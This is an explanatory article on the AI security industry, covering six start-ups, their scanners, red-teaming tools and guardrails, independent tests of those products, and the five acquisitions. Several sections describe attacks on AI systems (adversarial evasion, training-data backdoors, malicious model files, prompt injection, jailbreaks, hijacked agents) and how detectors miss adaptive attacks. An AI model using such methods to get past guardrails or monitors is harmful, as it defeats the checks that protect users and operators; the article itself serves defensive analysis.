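# Robust Intelligence, its rivals and the acquisition of AI security startups

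## Robust Intelligence and its five rivals before the acquisitions

Robust Intelligence was a San Francisco company that sold software for testing AI models and filtering their inputs and outputs. Yaron Singer, a Harvard computer scientist, and his former student Kojin Oshiba founded it in 2019, and the networking company Cisco announced in August 2024 that it was buying the start-up. Robust Intelligence belonged to a small industry called AI security, which protects AI models, and the applications that businesses build on them, from attack and misuse. Vendors sometimes also use the term for a different business, AI that does security work such as hunting for malware on a network. Five other start-ups sold competing products: CalypsoAI, HiddenLayer, Protect AI, Lakera and Prompt Security. Larger security and networking companies bought all of them in 2025 except HiddenLayer, which stayed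 independent.

### Why ordinary security software misses AI models

Antivirus software looks for malicious programs, conventional firewalls decide which network traffic may pass, and access controls decide who may open which file. These tools help protect the computers on which an AI model runs, but they offer little protection when someone attacks the model through its ordinary use. A model's response to an input depends on a large set of numbers that a training program has adjusted to fit example data, not on lines of code that a scanner could read. A hostile input can also come from a paying customer over a permitted connection and contain no malicious program.

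In 2019, attackers targeted Cylance, an antivirus company whose product used a machine-learning model to tell harmful files from harmless ones. By comparing the model's inputs with its outputs, they worked out how it reached its verdicts and could then get malware past it wherever the product was running. Three people who handled the response later founded HiddenLayer. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, HiddenLayer (2024) wrote that Cylance had held several security certifications at the time and that none of its controls had stopped the attack. HiddenLayer, which sells a remedy, also claims that existing security tools will not work well enough for AI, but one incident is not enough to establish that. Some attacks on AI systems use quite standard break-in methods, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI cybersecurity startup HiddenLayer raises $50M* (2023). The Cylance case supports the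 narrower claim that a company can pass its audits and still have no defence against someone who queries its model.

Cylance's attackers were looking for adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong, often so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. One example is a phishing email with a few odd changes that get it past an AI filter. Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker who slips mislabelled samples into a malware detector's training data can make it miss one particular piece of malware. Robust Intelligence's *Protect your AI applications with AI Firewall* cites research in which poisoning 0.01% of the data that large models use was enough to plant backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a chosen input.

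A malicious model file is closer to traditional malware. Developers routinely download finished models from public repositories, and some file formats can carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. In December 2022 HiddenLayer's researchers showed that an attacker could deliver ransomware this way, using a technique that many security products did not detect at the time.

The other two threats concern large language models, the systems chatbots use to generate text in reply to a prompt. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. For example, if a shop connects a customer-service chatbot to its order database, a visitor might get the chatbot to list other customers' addresses by typing that its earlier rules no longer apply. The second threat, leakage of company data, does not require an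 attacker. An employee who pastes an unsigned contract into ChatGPT to get a summary has put the text on another company's servers. Some employers responded by banning chatbots, as the investment firm Paladin Capital Group noted in *Enabling safe and confident use of large language models and generative AI*.

Prompt injection and chatbot leaks became a large commercial worry only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At least four of the six companies were founded before then, to protect something else.

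### Robust Intelligence from 2019 to 2024

Singer grew up in Tel Aviv, earned a doctorate at Berkeley, worked at Google and joined the Harvard faculty in 2013. He studied what happens when an algorithm treats a model's predictions as facts. *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, Warner's profile for the venture firm Sequoia Capital, gives Singer's example of a navigation program that uses predicted travel times to pick the fastest route. If the predictions are inaccurate, the route can be wrong however good the route-finding is. Oshiba, an undergraduate, got permission to take Singer's graduate seminar, and the two began writing papers together.

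One of those papers anticipated much of the company's later work. In *Robust Classification of Financial Risk*, Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues (2018), including Oshiba and Singer, used 421,095 applications to the online lender LendingClub to train and test a neural network that reproduced the lender's loan grades. These grades run from A to G and determine the interest rate. The network graded 94.46% of its test cases correctly. The researchers then altered the numbers in the applications slightly, and an average change of 1.3% per field was enough to make the network misgrade 95% of them. Changing only the ratio of loan to income often worked, and an applicant could do that without knowing any mathematics, by rounding a figure.

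The researchers defended the network by retraining it on manipulated applications in repeated rounds, each time giving more weight to the kind of manipulation it had handled worst. This raised its accuracy against the hardest kind from 50% to 70%. However, the network was their own stand-in for LendingClub's system, which they could not examine. The company adopted the same combination of an automatic search for a model's weaknesses and a defence fitted to them. Its early website, *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making*, described a product that learns where a particular model is weak and then wraps around it.

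Robust Intelligence struggled to find customers at first. JPMorgan Chase turned down a pilot in late 2019 because one of its engineers saw no need for it. The travel company Expedia became the first customer in September 2020, when it agreed to buy a convincing mock-up, since no working product existed. Before delivery, seven of the twelve employees left, discouraged that a year and a half of work had won only one customer. This account comes from Warner, who was telling a comeback story on an investor's website. Global Venturing, reporting the company's first $14 million of funding, said it had 15 staff and 10 clients. The two accounts are difficult to reconcile unless the ten included firms that were only trying the software.

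The company's funding is better documented. Shulman (2021), in *The Israeli Harvard professor who raised $30 million from Tiger Global*, lists $3 million of seed money before the pandemic, $11 million in March 2020 and $30 million in December 2021, a total of $44 million. Cisco's investment arm also put in an undisclosed amount, apparently in about 2022, so the total is probably somewhat higher. By the end of 2021 the company had dozens of clients, among them PayPal, Expedia and a large Japanese insurer. An interview published soon afterwards, Calcalist's *The man who’s restoring common logic to artificial intelligence*, also reports tens of millions of dollars in sales. That figure looks too high, because by Warner's account the company had one customer about a year earlier.

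These customers mostly bought protection against mistakes. The software ran hundreds of tests on a model before release, and a second component, called an AI firewall, checked the data going into the model once it was in use. In the Calcalist interview, Singer describes an insurer's form that supplies a birth year where the model expects an age, so the model prices a policy for someone aged 1,985. Robust Intelligence's own announcement of the 2021 round describes a class of fraud-detection models that gave entirely different results depending on whether one field had a capital letter, though nobody had attacked them. Expedia's head of data science also seems to have wanted quality control more than security. The platform did address deliberate manipulation, but the name "firewall" overstated the product's security role at this stage.

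The market then shifted to language models. In January 2023 Singer was close to a seven-figure contract with a large consulting firm when the firm's head of AI called to say that its chief executive now doubted that a product for predictive models (which return a score or a category) was still relevant. The chief executive had just returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where language models had dominated the conversation. Other customers froze their spending too. Oshiba took two engineers and set out to build a firewall for language models within six weeks, and within six months the whole company was working on it.

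A joint announcement that October with the database company MongoDB, *Robust Intelligence and MongoDB Partner to Secure Generative AI and Enterprise Data* (BigDATAwire, 2023), describes a firewall that checks both the text entering a language model and the reply for prompt injection, attempts to extract personal data, and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The product had kept its name, but earlier versions had inspected rows of a table rather than sentences.

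Cisco credits Robust Intelligence with the industry's first AI firewall. That may well be right for predictive models, but it is much less clear for language models. Arthur (2023), a New York company that monitors AI systems, announced what it called the first firewall for language models on 4 May 2023, five months before the MongoDB release.

The customer list in that release includes JPMorgan Chase, Deloitte, the US Department of Defense and Cisco. Cisco was therefore a customer as well as an investor before it bought Robust Intelligence, and Singer met the first company to pay for the language-model version at a Cisco conference. The networking company F5 had Robust Intelligence's firewall built into its own cloud platform, and it bought CalypsoAI a year after Cisco's announcement.

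### The five rivals

At the start, the six companies differed mainly in which AI they expected customers to worry about. Robust Intelligence, CalypsoAI, HiddenLayer and Protect AI began with predictive models and the code and data behind them. Lakera and Prompt Security became known for securing language models and employees' use of chatbots.

CalypsoAI was the oldest. Neil Serebryany founded it in Silicon Valley in 2018, according to both Paladin Capital Group, its lead investor, and The Irish Times (2024). He had been a venture capital investor and had worked on national-security innovation at the Department of Defense, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Neil Serebryany*. Axios' *AI security and ethics startup CalypsoAI lands $13 million in funding* (2020) reported that in July 2020 the company had 17 employees and sold mainly to the federal government and financial firms. Its early products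 were testing tools, including two described in CalypsoAI (2021). VESPR checked models of tabular data and images during development, and Fortika showed executives how image-recognition models performed on measures beyond accuracy. The Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security gave the company contracts. In 2023 it made the same shift as Robust Intelligence, with a gateway called Moderator that can block what employees send to a chatbot and what the chatbot sends back. It raised $23 million that year and more than $40 million in total before its sale, according to Paladin Capital Group.

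HiddenLayer came directly out of the Cylance attack. Chris Sestito, Tanner Burns and James Ballard, who had worked together at Cylance, founded it in Austin, Texas, in March 2022. At its public launch in July, HiddenLayer (2022) announced $6 million in seed funding and a product that monitors a model's inputs and outputs for signs of attack. The product doesn't need access to the model's workings or training data, which matters to customers whose models are trade secrets. HiddenLayer (2023) describes its early customers as large organisations in finance, government, defence and cybersecurity. Microsoft's venture fund M12 and Moore Strategic Ventures led a $50 million round in September 2023, which brought the company's total funding to $56 million.

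Ian Swanson, Daryan Dehghanpisheh and Badar Ahmed founded Protect AI in Seattle in 2022. Swanson and Dehghanpisheh had held senior AI jobs at Amazon's cloud division, and Ahmed had been an engineering leader at Oracle. Swanson had already sold two companies. Their first product, NB Defense, was a free tool for developers that scanned Jupyter notebooks, where much machine-learning code is first written, for exposed passwords and components with known flaws. Conventional code scanners could not read the notebooks properly, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity startup Protect AI launches with $13.5 million in funding* (2022). By August 2024 the company had five products and customers that GeekWire describes as ranging from national security organisations to Fortune 500 companies. It had expanded into language-model security partly by buying smaller firms, including SydeLabs, whose software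 automatically attacks language-model applications to find their weak points. Protect AI put its total funding at $108.5 million, of which $95 million came after ChatGPT's release. Robust Intelligence had raised all three of its published rounds before that release, so it had to rebuild its product with money it had raised earlier.

Lakera, in Zurich, had raised $30 million by July 2024. *Lakera snags $20 million to prevent business Gen AI apps from going* (Goldman, 2024) names David Haber, Matthias Kraft and Mateo Rojas-Carulla as its leaders but gives no founding year. Lakera's product screens what goes into and out of a company's chatbot, mainly for prompt injection, and won early customers such as Dropbox and Citi. Lakera also ran Gandalf, a free online game in which players try to trick an AI system, and used their attempts to keep its filter up to date. The company claimed that the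 game produced tens of thousands of new attacks a day. Citi's venture arm, which invested in 2024, later singled out this training data as what set Lakera apart, in *Congratulating Lakera on its recent acquisition* (Purushotham, 2025). It was still unclear in 2024 which companies belonged to this market. Goldman lists as competitors HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which organise outside hackers to look for flaws, but none of the other five companies covered here.

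Prompt Security started with employees' use of AI. Its software puts an extension in each worker's browser, finds out which AI services staff are using, and can block a service or strip confidential data from what they type. It also checks AI-written code and guards a company's own AI applications. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) does not give the company's founders, founding date or total funding, but the reported price of $250 million to $300 million was more than ten times what it had raised, which puts that total below $30 million. Its natural first buyer was a security department worried about chatbots, even at a company that had built no AI of its own.

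## How the six companies' products work and differ

The six companies' products do four jobs at different points in the life of an AI system. Model scanning happens before a company loads someone else's model. Automated testing happens before release. Runtime guardrails filter a model's inputs and outputs once it is in use. Monitoring covers what employees send to outside AI services and what agents (AI systems that act through tools) do with their tools. Most of the companies started with one or two of these jobs and later added others.

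### Model scanning

A scanner such as Protect AI's Guardian inspects a stored model file without running it. The main worry is Pickle, a Python format that stores a model as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Most of the instructions are harmless, but they can call almost any function on the computer that loads the file. The scanner reads the instructions, compares the functions they call with a list of dangerous ones, and returns a verdict such as "safe", "suspicious" or "unsafe". The customer can then block unsafe files from entering its network. HiddenLayer's scanner does the same job, and the CyberSecTools product directory (*Protect AI Guardian vs HiddenLayer AISec Platform*) lists it as also covering the files that make up agents.

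Pickle is still used, even though safer formats exist. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found Pickle-based models in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models.

Scanners fail in two main ways. Harmless and malicious models may call the same function, so a scanner cannot tell them apart by the function's name alone. And if the scanner cannot open the package that holds the instructions, it checks nothing. Qin and colleagues measured both problems in ModelScan, the free scanner that, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), underlies Guardian. They ran it on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, and it returned a verdict on only 833 of the 1,051. Among those 833, it wrongly flagged 4.9% of the harmless models and passed seven malicious ones, a miss rate of 8.4%. Of all 92 malicious models, including those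 it could not analyse, ModelScan flagged about 76, or 83%.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller collection, where ModelScan caught 75 of 84 malicious files and wrongly flagged 16 of 252 harmless ones. The two results are not fully independent, because Qin and colleagues took 336 of their models from this collection.

ModelScan did much worse on malicious models that people had uploaded to Hugging Face. The same researchers built ModelShield, which runs each model in isolation and records what it does to the computer. They used it on 105,000 models uploaded to the site in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, of which ModelScan flagged 12. The comparison favours ModelShield because the 41 include only models that it detected. On the labelled collection, ModelShield caught only 47 of the 84 malicious files, largely because many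 of them do nothing harmful when run. Still, one of the 41 would have given an attacker remote control of the victim's machine, and it was downloaded 108 times in three days without any of Hugging Face's scanners detecting it.

Guardian is a commercial product and may do better than ModelScan, but the public evidence on it is thin. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the site runs Guardian on every public repository, so Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) could test it for *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* by uploading files, with the site's permission. Of seven malicious files, most of them exploiting flaws that the team had disclosed some weeks earlier, Guardian flagged three, reported no issue with three and returned no result for one. It also flagged two of four harmless files. Eleven files are far too few to estimate a detection rate. However,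 two of the files that Guardian passed were in a format it did not cover, and Hugging Face still labelled both "Safe". A buyer should therefore find out whether files that the scanner did not check can also get a clean result.

Protect AI's own figures count risky features rather than confirmed attacks. By April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. ModelShield's 41 in 105,000 suggests that few of these issues were attacks.

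### Automated red teaming and model validation

A testing product needs access to a working model, usually through the same interface that customers use, and a description of what the model is supposed to do. For predictive models, Robust Intelligence's software altered the input records and looked for outputs that changed when they should not have. For language models, a testing product sends large numbers of attack prompts, and a second program, often another language model, judges whether each reply broke the rules. The customer gets a report of failures by type of attack, which it can use to fix the application or decide what a guardrail should block. CalypsoAI was selling this kind of automated attack testing by 2025.

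Such a test can find only the weaknesses that its own attacks reach, and attack collections differ greatly. Palit and Woods (2025) showed this incidentally while testing filters in *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*. They wrote some attack prompts by hand and generated the rest with three automatic tools. Protect AI's free filter, LLM Guard, let through 1.7% of the prompts from one tool, Garak, and 88% of those from another, PromptMap. CalypsoAI's Moderator let through 37% and 100% respectively. The groups of prompts were small, but a buyer who had tested LLM Guard with Garak alone would have thought it blocked almost every attack.

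The program that judges the replies also makes mistakes, and a pass applies only to the model as tested. Customers have to test again whenever they change the model or its instructions, which is a reasonable argument for a subscription. Wavestone, a consultancy that maps the AI security market, advises companies to buy these tools because keeping an attack collection current in-house is expensive, and because the reports help show compliance with laws such as the EU's AI Act. It is hard to say which vendor's tests are best, because a fair comparison would need a target with known weaknesses, and nobody has a complete list of them for a large language model.

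### Runtime guardrails

Lakera Guard is a guardrail that does little besides filtering. An application sends it a message or a whole conversation, and Lakera's service returns whether it has flagged the text. It can also return a breakdown by detector, according to *Lakera Guard*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation. The detectors cover prompt injection, harmful content, personal data and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety rules. The application then either blocks the message or lets it through. Robust Intelligence's AI Firewall worked in much the same way.

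The detector is usually a small model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each message and flags those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

Palit and Woods tested three of the six companies' filters at about the time of the first acquisition. Their 500 prompts, 379 malicious and 121 harmless, targeted four invented applications, including a banking assistant and a translator. Lakera Guard caught 50% of the attacks and flagged 5.7% of the harmless prompts. CalypsoAI's Moderator caught 30% and flagged 8.2%, and LLM Guard caught 60% and flagged 12.3%. When each application's own instructions were added to the prompt, Lakera's detection rate rose to 71% and its false-alarm rate to 14%, while LLM Guard's false-alarm rate tripled to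 36%. The false-alarm rates are rough because they are based on only 121 prompts, of which Lakera's 5.7% is seven. The study has no results for Robust Intelligence or Prompt Security because neither offered a trial version.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a newer test of 33 systems from 17 developers, found much higher detection rates. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail vendor. On two public sets of prompt injections, Lakera Guard in its default setting caught 95.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts. Another detector, PIGuard, caught 92.1% and wrongly flagged only 0.3%. On jailbreaks, Lakera Guard caught 95.3% but also flagged 81.9% of harmless prompts. The 81.9% is easier to excuse than the 14.4% because it partly depends on labelling. Waibl and colleagues counted innocent questions wrapped in a jailbreak as harmless, but some security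 teams would want them flagged.

Harmless text that resembles an attack is a general problem for these filters. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested Protect AI's free prompt-injection classifier, which caught 85.8% of attacks in the standard test set. The classifier also flagged 21.6% of 1,472 harmless prompts chosen or written to discuss security or read like instructions, and 45% of harmless prompts reformatted to look like, for instance, output from a tool. Lowering the threshold until the classifier caught 91.3% of attacks raised the false-alarm rate on the first set of harmless prompts to 32.2%. These are stress tests, and ordinary traffic would produce fewer false alarms, but programmers and security staff routinely write this kind of prompt. Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, likewise found that guardrails often mistook code-review requests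 for attacks.

A product's measured performance can depend heavily on the test. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) reports that LLM Guard caught every attack in a set meant to extract a model's hidden instructions, though it also raised the most false alarms of the three tools compared. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), LLM Guard caught none of the attacks in a deliberately difficult set once the researchers held its false alarms to 1%. Both results can be right, since the tests used different prompts and thresholds.

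Vendors' own figures are better than these. Lakera has advertised a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to 0.2%. According to *Gate AI* (2026), a competitor's paper, that figure comes from Lakera's internal benchmark, with the filter tuned for each customer. Palit and Woods measured 0.7% for Lakera on an easier public dataset, and tuning to one customer's predictable traffic could plausibly lower that further. A buyer is unlikely to get the advertised rate before the filter is tuned.

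All these tests used fixed sets of prompts. Attackers who can adapt to a filter generally defeat it. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adaptive attacks compromised two web-browsing agents protected by a detector in 91.5% and 87.0% of runs. Retraining the detector on those attacks cut both rates to zero, but the detector then flagged 38.9% and 76.7% of similar-looking legitimate notices.

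### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that a company's applications receive 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The filter catches 95 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, which is 9,999. The share of alerts that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%.

The filter is wrong about only 1% of harmless prompts, but more than 99 in 100 of its alerts are false because the base rate, the share of prompts that are attacks, is so low. Benchmarks don't show this effect because they contain so many attacks. Three quarters of Palit and Woods's prompts were malicious, and at that proportion nearly every alert is real.

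The example also assumes a higher detection rate than detectors achieved in *From Detection to Decision* (2026). Held to a 1% false-alarm rate, those detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks in a mixed test set. At 12.5%, the company would catch 12 or 13 of its 100 attacks and still have 9,999 false alarms.

If an analyst needs two minutes per alert, the filter in the example creates 336 hours of work a day, enough to occupy 42 people full-time. No company will hire that many, so the filter has to either block requests automatically or write to a log that people check after something has gone wrong. Automatic blocking would refuse one legitimate request in a hundred. A shop could probably accept that from its chatbot if customers can rephrase, but a hospital might not.

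By the same arithmetic, a buyer has more reason to bargain over the false-alarm rate than the detection rate. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would catch five more attacks a day, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alerts a day. Even then, only about 9% of alerts would be real. Because the false-alarm rate that matters is the one on the buyer's own traffic, a trial on a few weeks of real prompts is more useful than a benchmark score.

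Another option is to check fewer prompts. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which works through the same problem for fraud detection, recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. If 10,000 of the million prompts lead to a payment or a change in someone's account, and 40 of the 100 attacks are among them, the same filter used only on those prompts would catch 38 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. More than a quarter of its alerts would be real, and one person could review all the alerts in an afternoon.

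Model scanners also raise many false alarms. The ModelShield researchers ran four conventional scanners, including ModelScan, on 10,000 Hugging Face models. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, of which manual inspection confirmed eight, or 1.4%, as malicious. Scanner alerts are easier to handle than alerts about prompts, however, because a company downloads far fewer models than it receives prompts, and someone can review each alert.

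### Employees' AI use and agents' tool calls

Prompt Security's browser extension monitors a different flow of text, from employees to AI services that their employer does not run. It checks the service's address and whatever the employee types or pastes against company policy. It can block the service, remove confidential data or just record the event.

A tool that looks for patterns can catch card numbers and passwords, but it will tend to miss a paragraph about an unannounced merger, which has no recognisable pattern. The extension also doesn't cover employees' own phones. It works best against carelessness, which is most of what employers worry about here, and poorly against someone who intends to take data out.

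Agents need a different kind of check because the damage comes from their actions. Many agents connect to email, calendars and databases through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to tools. According to Wavestone, the protocol's dangers include stolen access tokens, tools that do not verify who is calling them, and malicious instructions inside ordinary-looking content. Prompt Security sold a gateway that sits between the agent and its tools. The gateway receives each request, with the name of the tool and the details of the action, and can allow, block or log it according to the customer's rules.

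Rules of this kind work well when an action is never acceptable, such as a support agent deleting a customer database. They work less well when every step is permitted but the combination is wrong. An agent may have good reason to read a contract and to send email, but a hijacked agent can use the same two tools to send the contract to a stranger. Detecting this requires a judgement about the agent's purpose, which current detectors make poorly. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, from Mozilla.ai, tested free guardrail models on agents and found that some showed promise at spotting prompt injection, but that serious gaps remained in protecting the agents' calls to tools. Detectors can also raise many false alerts when attacks are rare. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) scored well on a standard measure of accuracy,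 yet raised 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks.

### Where the product ranges had converged

The table shows each company's product range just before its sale, except HiddenLayer's, which is shown as of late 2026. A dash marks a function outside the company's main range. Private companies rarely publish complete product lists, so a dash does not prove that the company sold no such product.

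| Company and date | Model scanning | Red teaming and validation | Runtime guardrail | Employee use and agents' tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence, August 2024 | Public database of risks in open models | Automated tests of predictive and language models | AI Firewall | – |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | Guardian; free ModelScan | Recon | Layer; free LLM Guard and Rebuff | Radar, an inventory of AI components |
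| Prompt Security, August 2025 | – | Free tool for attacking one's own application | Filter for a company's own AI applications | Browser extension; gateway for agents' tools |
| CalypsoAI, September 2025 | – | Automated attacks on language models | Filter for prompts and replies | Gateway for employees' chatbot use |
| Lakera, September 2025 | – | Lakera Red | Lakera Guard | Guard can screen whole conversations |
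| HiddenLayer, late 2026 | Scanner for models and agent files | Attack simulation | Runtime protection | Monitoring of agents' tool use, including coding agents |

All six companies offered some form of testing and a guardrail. Wavestone saw the same overlap across the wider market in 2025, when it merged its category for detecting attacks on machine-learning models with its category for language-model firewalls. The six still differed in what else they offered. Scanning came mainly from Protect AI and HiddenLayer, the two companies most concerned with models as files, and control of employees' chatbot use came mainly from Prompt Security and CalypsoAI.

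Protect AI had come closest to offering a full range of products by the time it was sold. It marketed Guardian, Recon and Layer as one platform covering the stages from choosing a model to using it daily, and AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for business software, listed Radar as a fourth product. HiddenLayer has since offered a similar range and gone further in protecting agents. Its funding announcement, HiddenLayer (2026), describes software that stops agents from misusing tools and a new product for AI systems that write code. Wavestone observed in 2025 that the first protections for agents were arriving as added features of existing products rather than from new companies.

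Several of the companies also released free software and data. Protect AI published ModelScan, LLM Guard and Rebuff, a second prompt-injection detector, and Lakera published PINT, a benchmark for comparing such detectors. Free tools introduce developers to a vendor long before a sale, but their quality varied. In Palit and Woods's test, Rebuff took 29 seconds per prompt and flagged 68% of the harmless ones. Researchers can test free tools without asking permission, which skews the public evidence toward them. Protect AI has the largest number of independent measurements among the six companies, but nearly all are of products that its paying customers may not have been using.

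## The five acquisitions: prices, terms and what became of the products

All five buyers were established technology companies that added AI security to products they already sold. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in September 2024, and the other four purchases followed in 2025. Three buyers reported paying between $180 million and $190 million, and Palo Alto Networks paid $634.5 million for Protect AI. Cisco did not announce a price. Press and analyst estimates are mostly higher, probably because they include payments that the buyers record separately.

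### Cisco and Robust Intelligence

Cisco mainly sells networking equipment. In the quarter when it completed the purchase, networking brought in $6.75 billion of its $13.84 billion revenue and security products brought in $2.02 billion, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2024), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator.

Cisco, which already owned a stake in Robust Intelligence, announced the deal in August 2024 and completed it on 24 September. In the announcement, Cisco (2024) said it would build the start-up's checks into its own security and networking products so that it could inspect AI traffic along its existing routes. Customers would not have to send their prompts through a new company's filter, which would remove one obstacle to selling a guardrail.

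Cisco's accounts point to a lower price than the outside estimates of $400 million to $500 million. They record a total purchase price of $225 million, mostly in cash, for all the companies Cisco finished buying between late July and 26 October 2024. Robust Intelligence was one of several, so its recorded price was probably below that. Cisco valued the whole group's technology at $93 million and its customer relationships at $12 million, a small sum given that Robust Intelligence's customers included JPMorgan Chase and Deloitte.

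The recorded price excludes money that Cisco promised to employees on condition that they stayed. Accounting rules treat this money as pay for future work, even if the employees see it as part of the price of their company. Cisco's expense for such promises was $297 million in that quarter, up from $49 million a year earlier, and it expected to owe up to $1.3 billion more in cash. Those totals cover all its acquisitions, including Splunk, a far larger company that it had bought earlier in 2024. If Robust Intelligence cost $400 million, at least $175 million of that must have been outside the recorded price, or at least $275 million if it cost $500 million.

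### Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI

Palo Alto Networks is a cybersecurity company that became known for its firewalls. It had revenue of $9.22 billion in the year to July 2025, according to its *Letter from our Chair*. Its strategy is to persuade customers to replace separate security products with a few broad platforms. It had already launched an AI security platform, Prisma AIRS, when it announced the purchase of Protect AI in April 2025.

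The company completed the deal on 22 July. Palo Alto Networks (2025) said Protect AI's products would complement Prisma AIRS, which would now cover model scanning, red teaming, runtime protection, agents and posture management (listing a customer's AI systems and checking their settings for risk). Protect AI had been selling its own platform with much the same range.

This price is the best documented of the five. The acquisitions note in Palo Alto Networks' *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the regulator, gives a total of $634.5 million, with $607.4 million in cash and $27.1 million in replacement awards, which are awards of Palo Alto shares that replace those employees held in the start-up. Palo Alto issued $106.5 million of these awards but counted only the part that employees had earned before the sale toward the purchase price. The other $79.4 million is pay for work after the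 sale.

The same accounts show a $513.6 million liability for contingent consideration, meaning payments that depend on later events. Palo Alto owes this money to IBM for customers who move over from QRadar, a security product whose cloud business Palo Alto bought in 2024. The liability is unrelated to Protect AI.

Buyers also have to state what they acquired. Palo Alto Networks valued Protect AI's technology at $70 million, to be written off over five years, and recorded $50.5 million of cash held by the company. Most of the rest, $515.8 million, is goodwill, the part of a price that exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can identify. Palo Alto attributes it mainly to Protect AI's workforce and the expected benefits of combining the two companies' products. Technology made up 11% of the price, compared with 14% to 29% in the three other start-up purchases that the note itemises.

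Palo Alto assigned no separate value to Protect AI's customer relationships. For the QRadar assets, it had valued customer relationships at $464 million out of $1.14 billion. The allocation was preliminary, and accountants' valuations are a rough guide to a buyer's motives, but it suggests that Palo Alto was paying for a team and for products its own sales force could sell, and much less for Protect AI's existing business.

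### SentinelOne and Prompt Security

SentinelOne sells software that detects and stops attacks on laptops, servers and cloud systems. Fenwick, the law firm that represented it, said that buying Prompt Security extended that business to generative AI and agents. SentinelOne and Prompt Security signed the agreement on 5 August 2025 and completed the acquisition on 5 September.

CTech's *This is our AI advantage* put the price of Prompt Security at $250 million, and other reports went as high as $300 million. SentinelOne's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the regulator, gives a total of about $180 million in cash and shares, including 1,555,099 SentinelOne shares. As is common, SentinelOne held back part of both the cash and the shares to cover compensation that certain former owners of Prompt Security might later owe it, for instance for a liability discovered after the sale.

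This was a large purchase for SentinelOne. The price was 18% of the company's expected revenue for the year, which was about $1 billion. Palo Alto paid about 7% of its annual sales for Protect AI.

### F5 and CalypsoAI

F5 sells equipment and software that sit between applications and their users, distributing traffic and blocking attacks. In September 2025 it announced that it was buying CalypsoAI. F5 said customers wanted to test AI systems at scale, set guardrails that would keep working when the underlying model changed, and keep records for auditors. F5 had previously offered Robust Intelligence's firewall on its cloud platform, but Cisco now owned that product. Buying CalypsoAI gave F5 its own guardrail, though F5 did not give this as a reason in its announcement.

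F5 stated a price of $180 million for CalypsoAI, financed mainly with cash, and expected to complete the deal by 30 September. This is consistent with its accounts, which show that it spent $171 million on acquisitions in the year to that date, net of the cash the acquired companies held, according to edgar.tools, which republishes company filings. CalypsoAI's Irish lawyers, McCann FitzGerald, also give the price as $180 million and say F5 would combine CalypsoAI's operations with its existing software development base in County Cork.

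F5 expected its purchase of CalypsoAI to have no material effect on its own revenue, so the seven-year-old company's sales must have been small by F5's standards.

### Check Point and Lakera

Check Point, another long-established firewall company, is based in Tel Aviv and had revenue of $2.73 billion in 2025. It announced the purchase of Lakera in September of that year and completed it in the fourth quarter. The press reported a price of $300 million. Check Point's annual results (2026) give about $190 million in net cash consideration, which is the cash it paid minus the cash Lakera held. Check Point's chief executive, Nadav Zafrir, described its 2026 strategy as securing customers' adoption of AI across their whole business.

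### Why the reported prices and the company figures differ

| Start-up and buyer | Completed | Outside estimate | Company figure | What the company figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence, Cisco | 24 September 2024 | $400–500 million | No price announced; at most $225 million in the accounts | All companies bought that quarter, without pay that depends on staying |
| Protect AI, Palo Alto Networks | 22 July 2025 | $650 million | $634.5 million | Cash, plus staff awards earned before the sale |
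| Prompt Security, SentinelOne | 5 September 2025 | $250–300 million | About $180 million | Cash and shares, including amounts held back |
| CalypsoAI, F5 | Expected by 30 September 2025 | $180 million | $180 million | Purchase price, mainly cash |
| Lakera, Check Point | Fourth quarter of 2025 | $300 million | About $190 million | Cash paid minus Lakera's own cash |

Several prices for Protect AI are correct, and they differ by up to $157 million depending on what is counted. Palo Alto paid $607.4 million in cash and got a company that held $50.5 million in cash, so the net cash cost was $556.9 million. The purchase price in the accounts is $634.5 million, or $713.9 million including awards that employees had yet to earn. The press estimate of $650 million is within 3% of the price in the accounts.

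The $300 million press figure for Lakera is $110 million more than the net cash Check Point paid. Lakera's own cash can explain only a little of the gap, because the company had raised $30 million by July 2024. If the press figure is right, most of the difference must have come from shares, later payments or awards to staff, none of which count as net cash. Check Point reported no such payments in its results, so the press figure may be too high.

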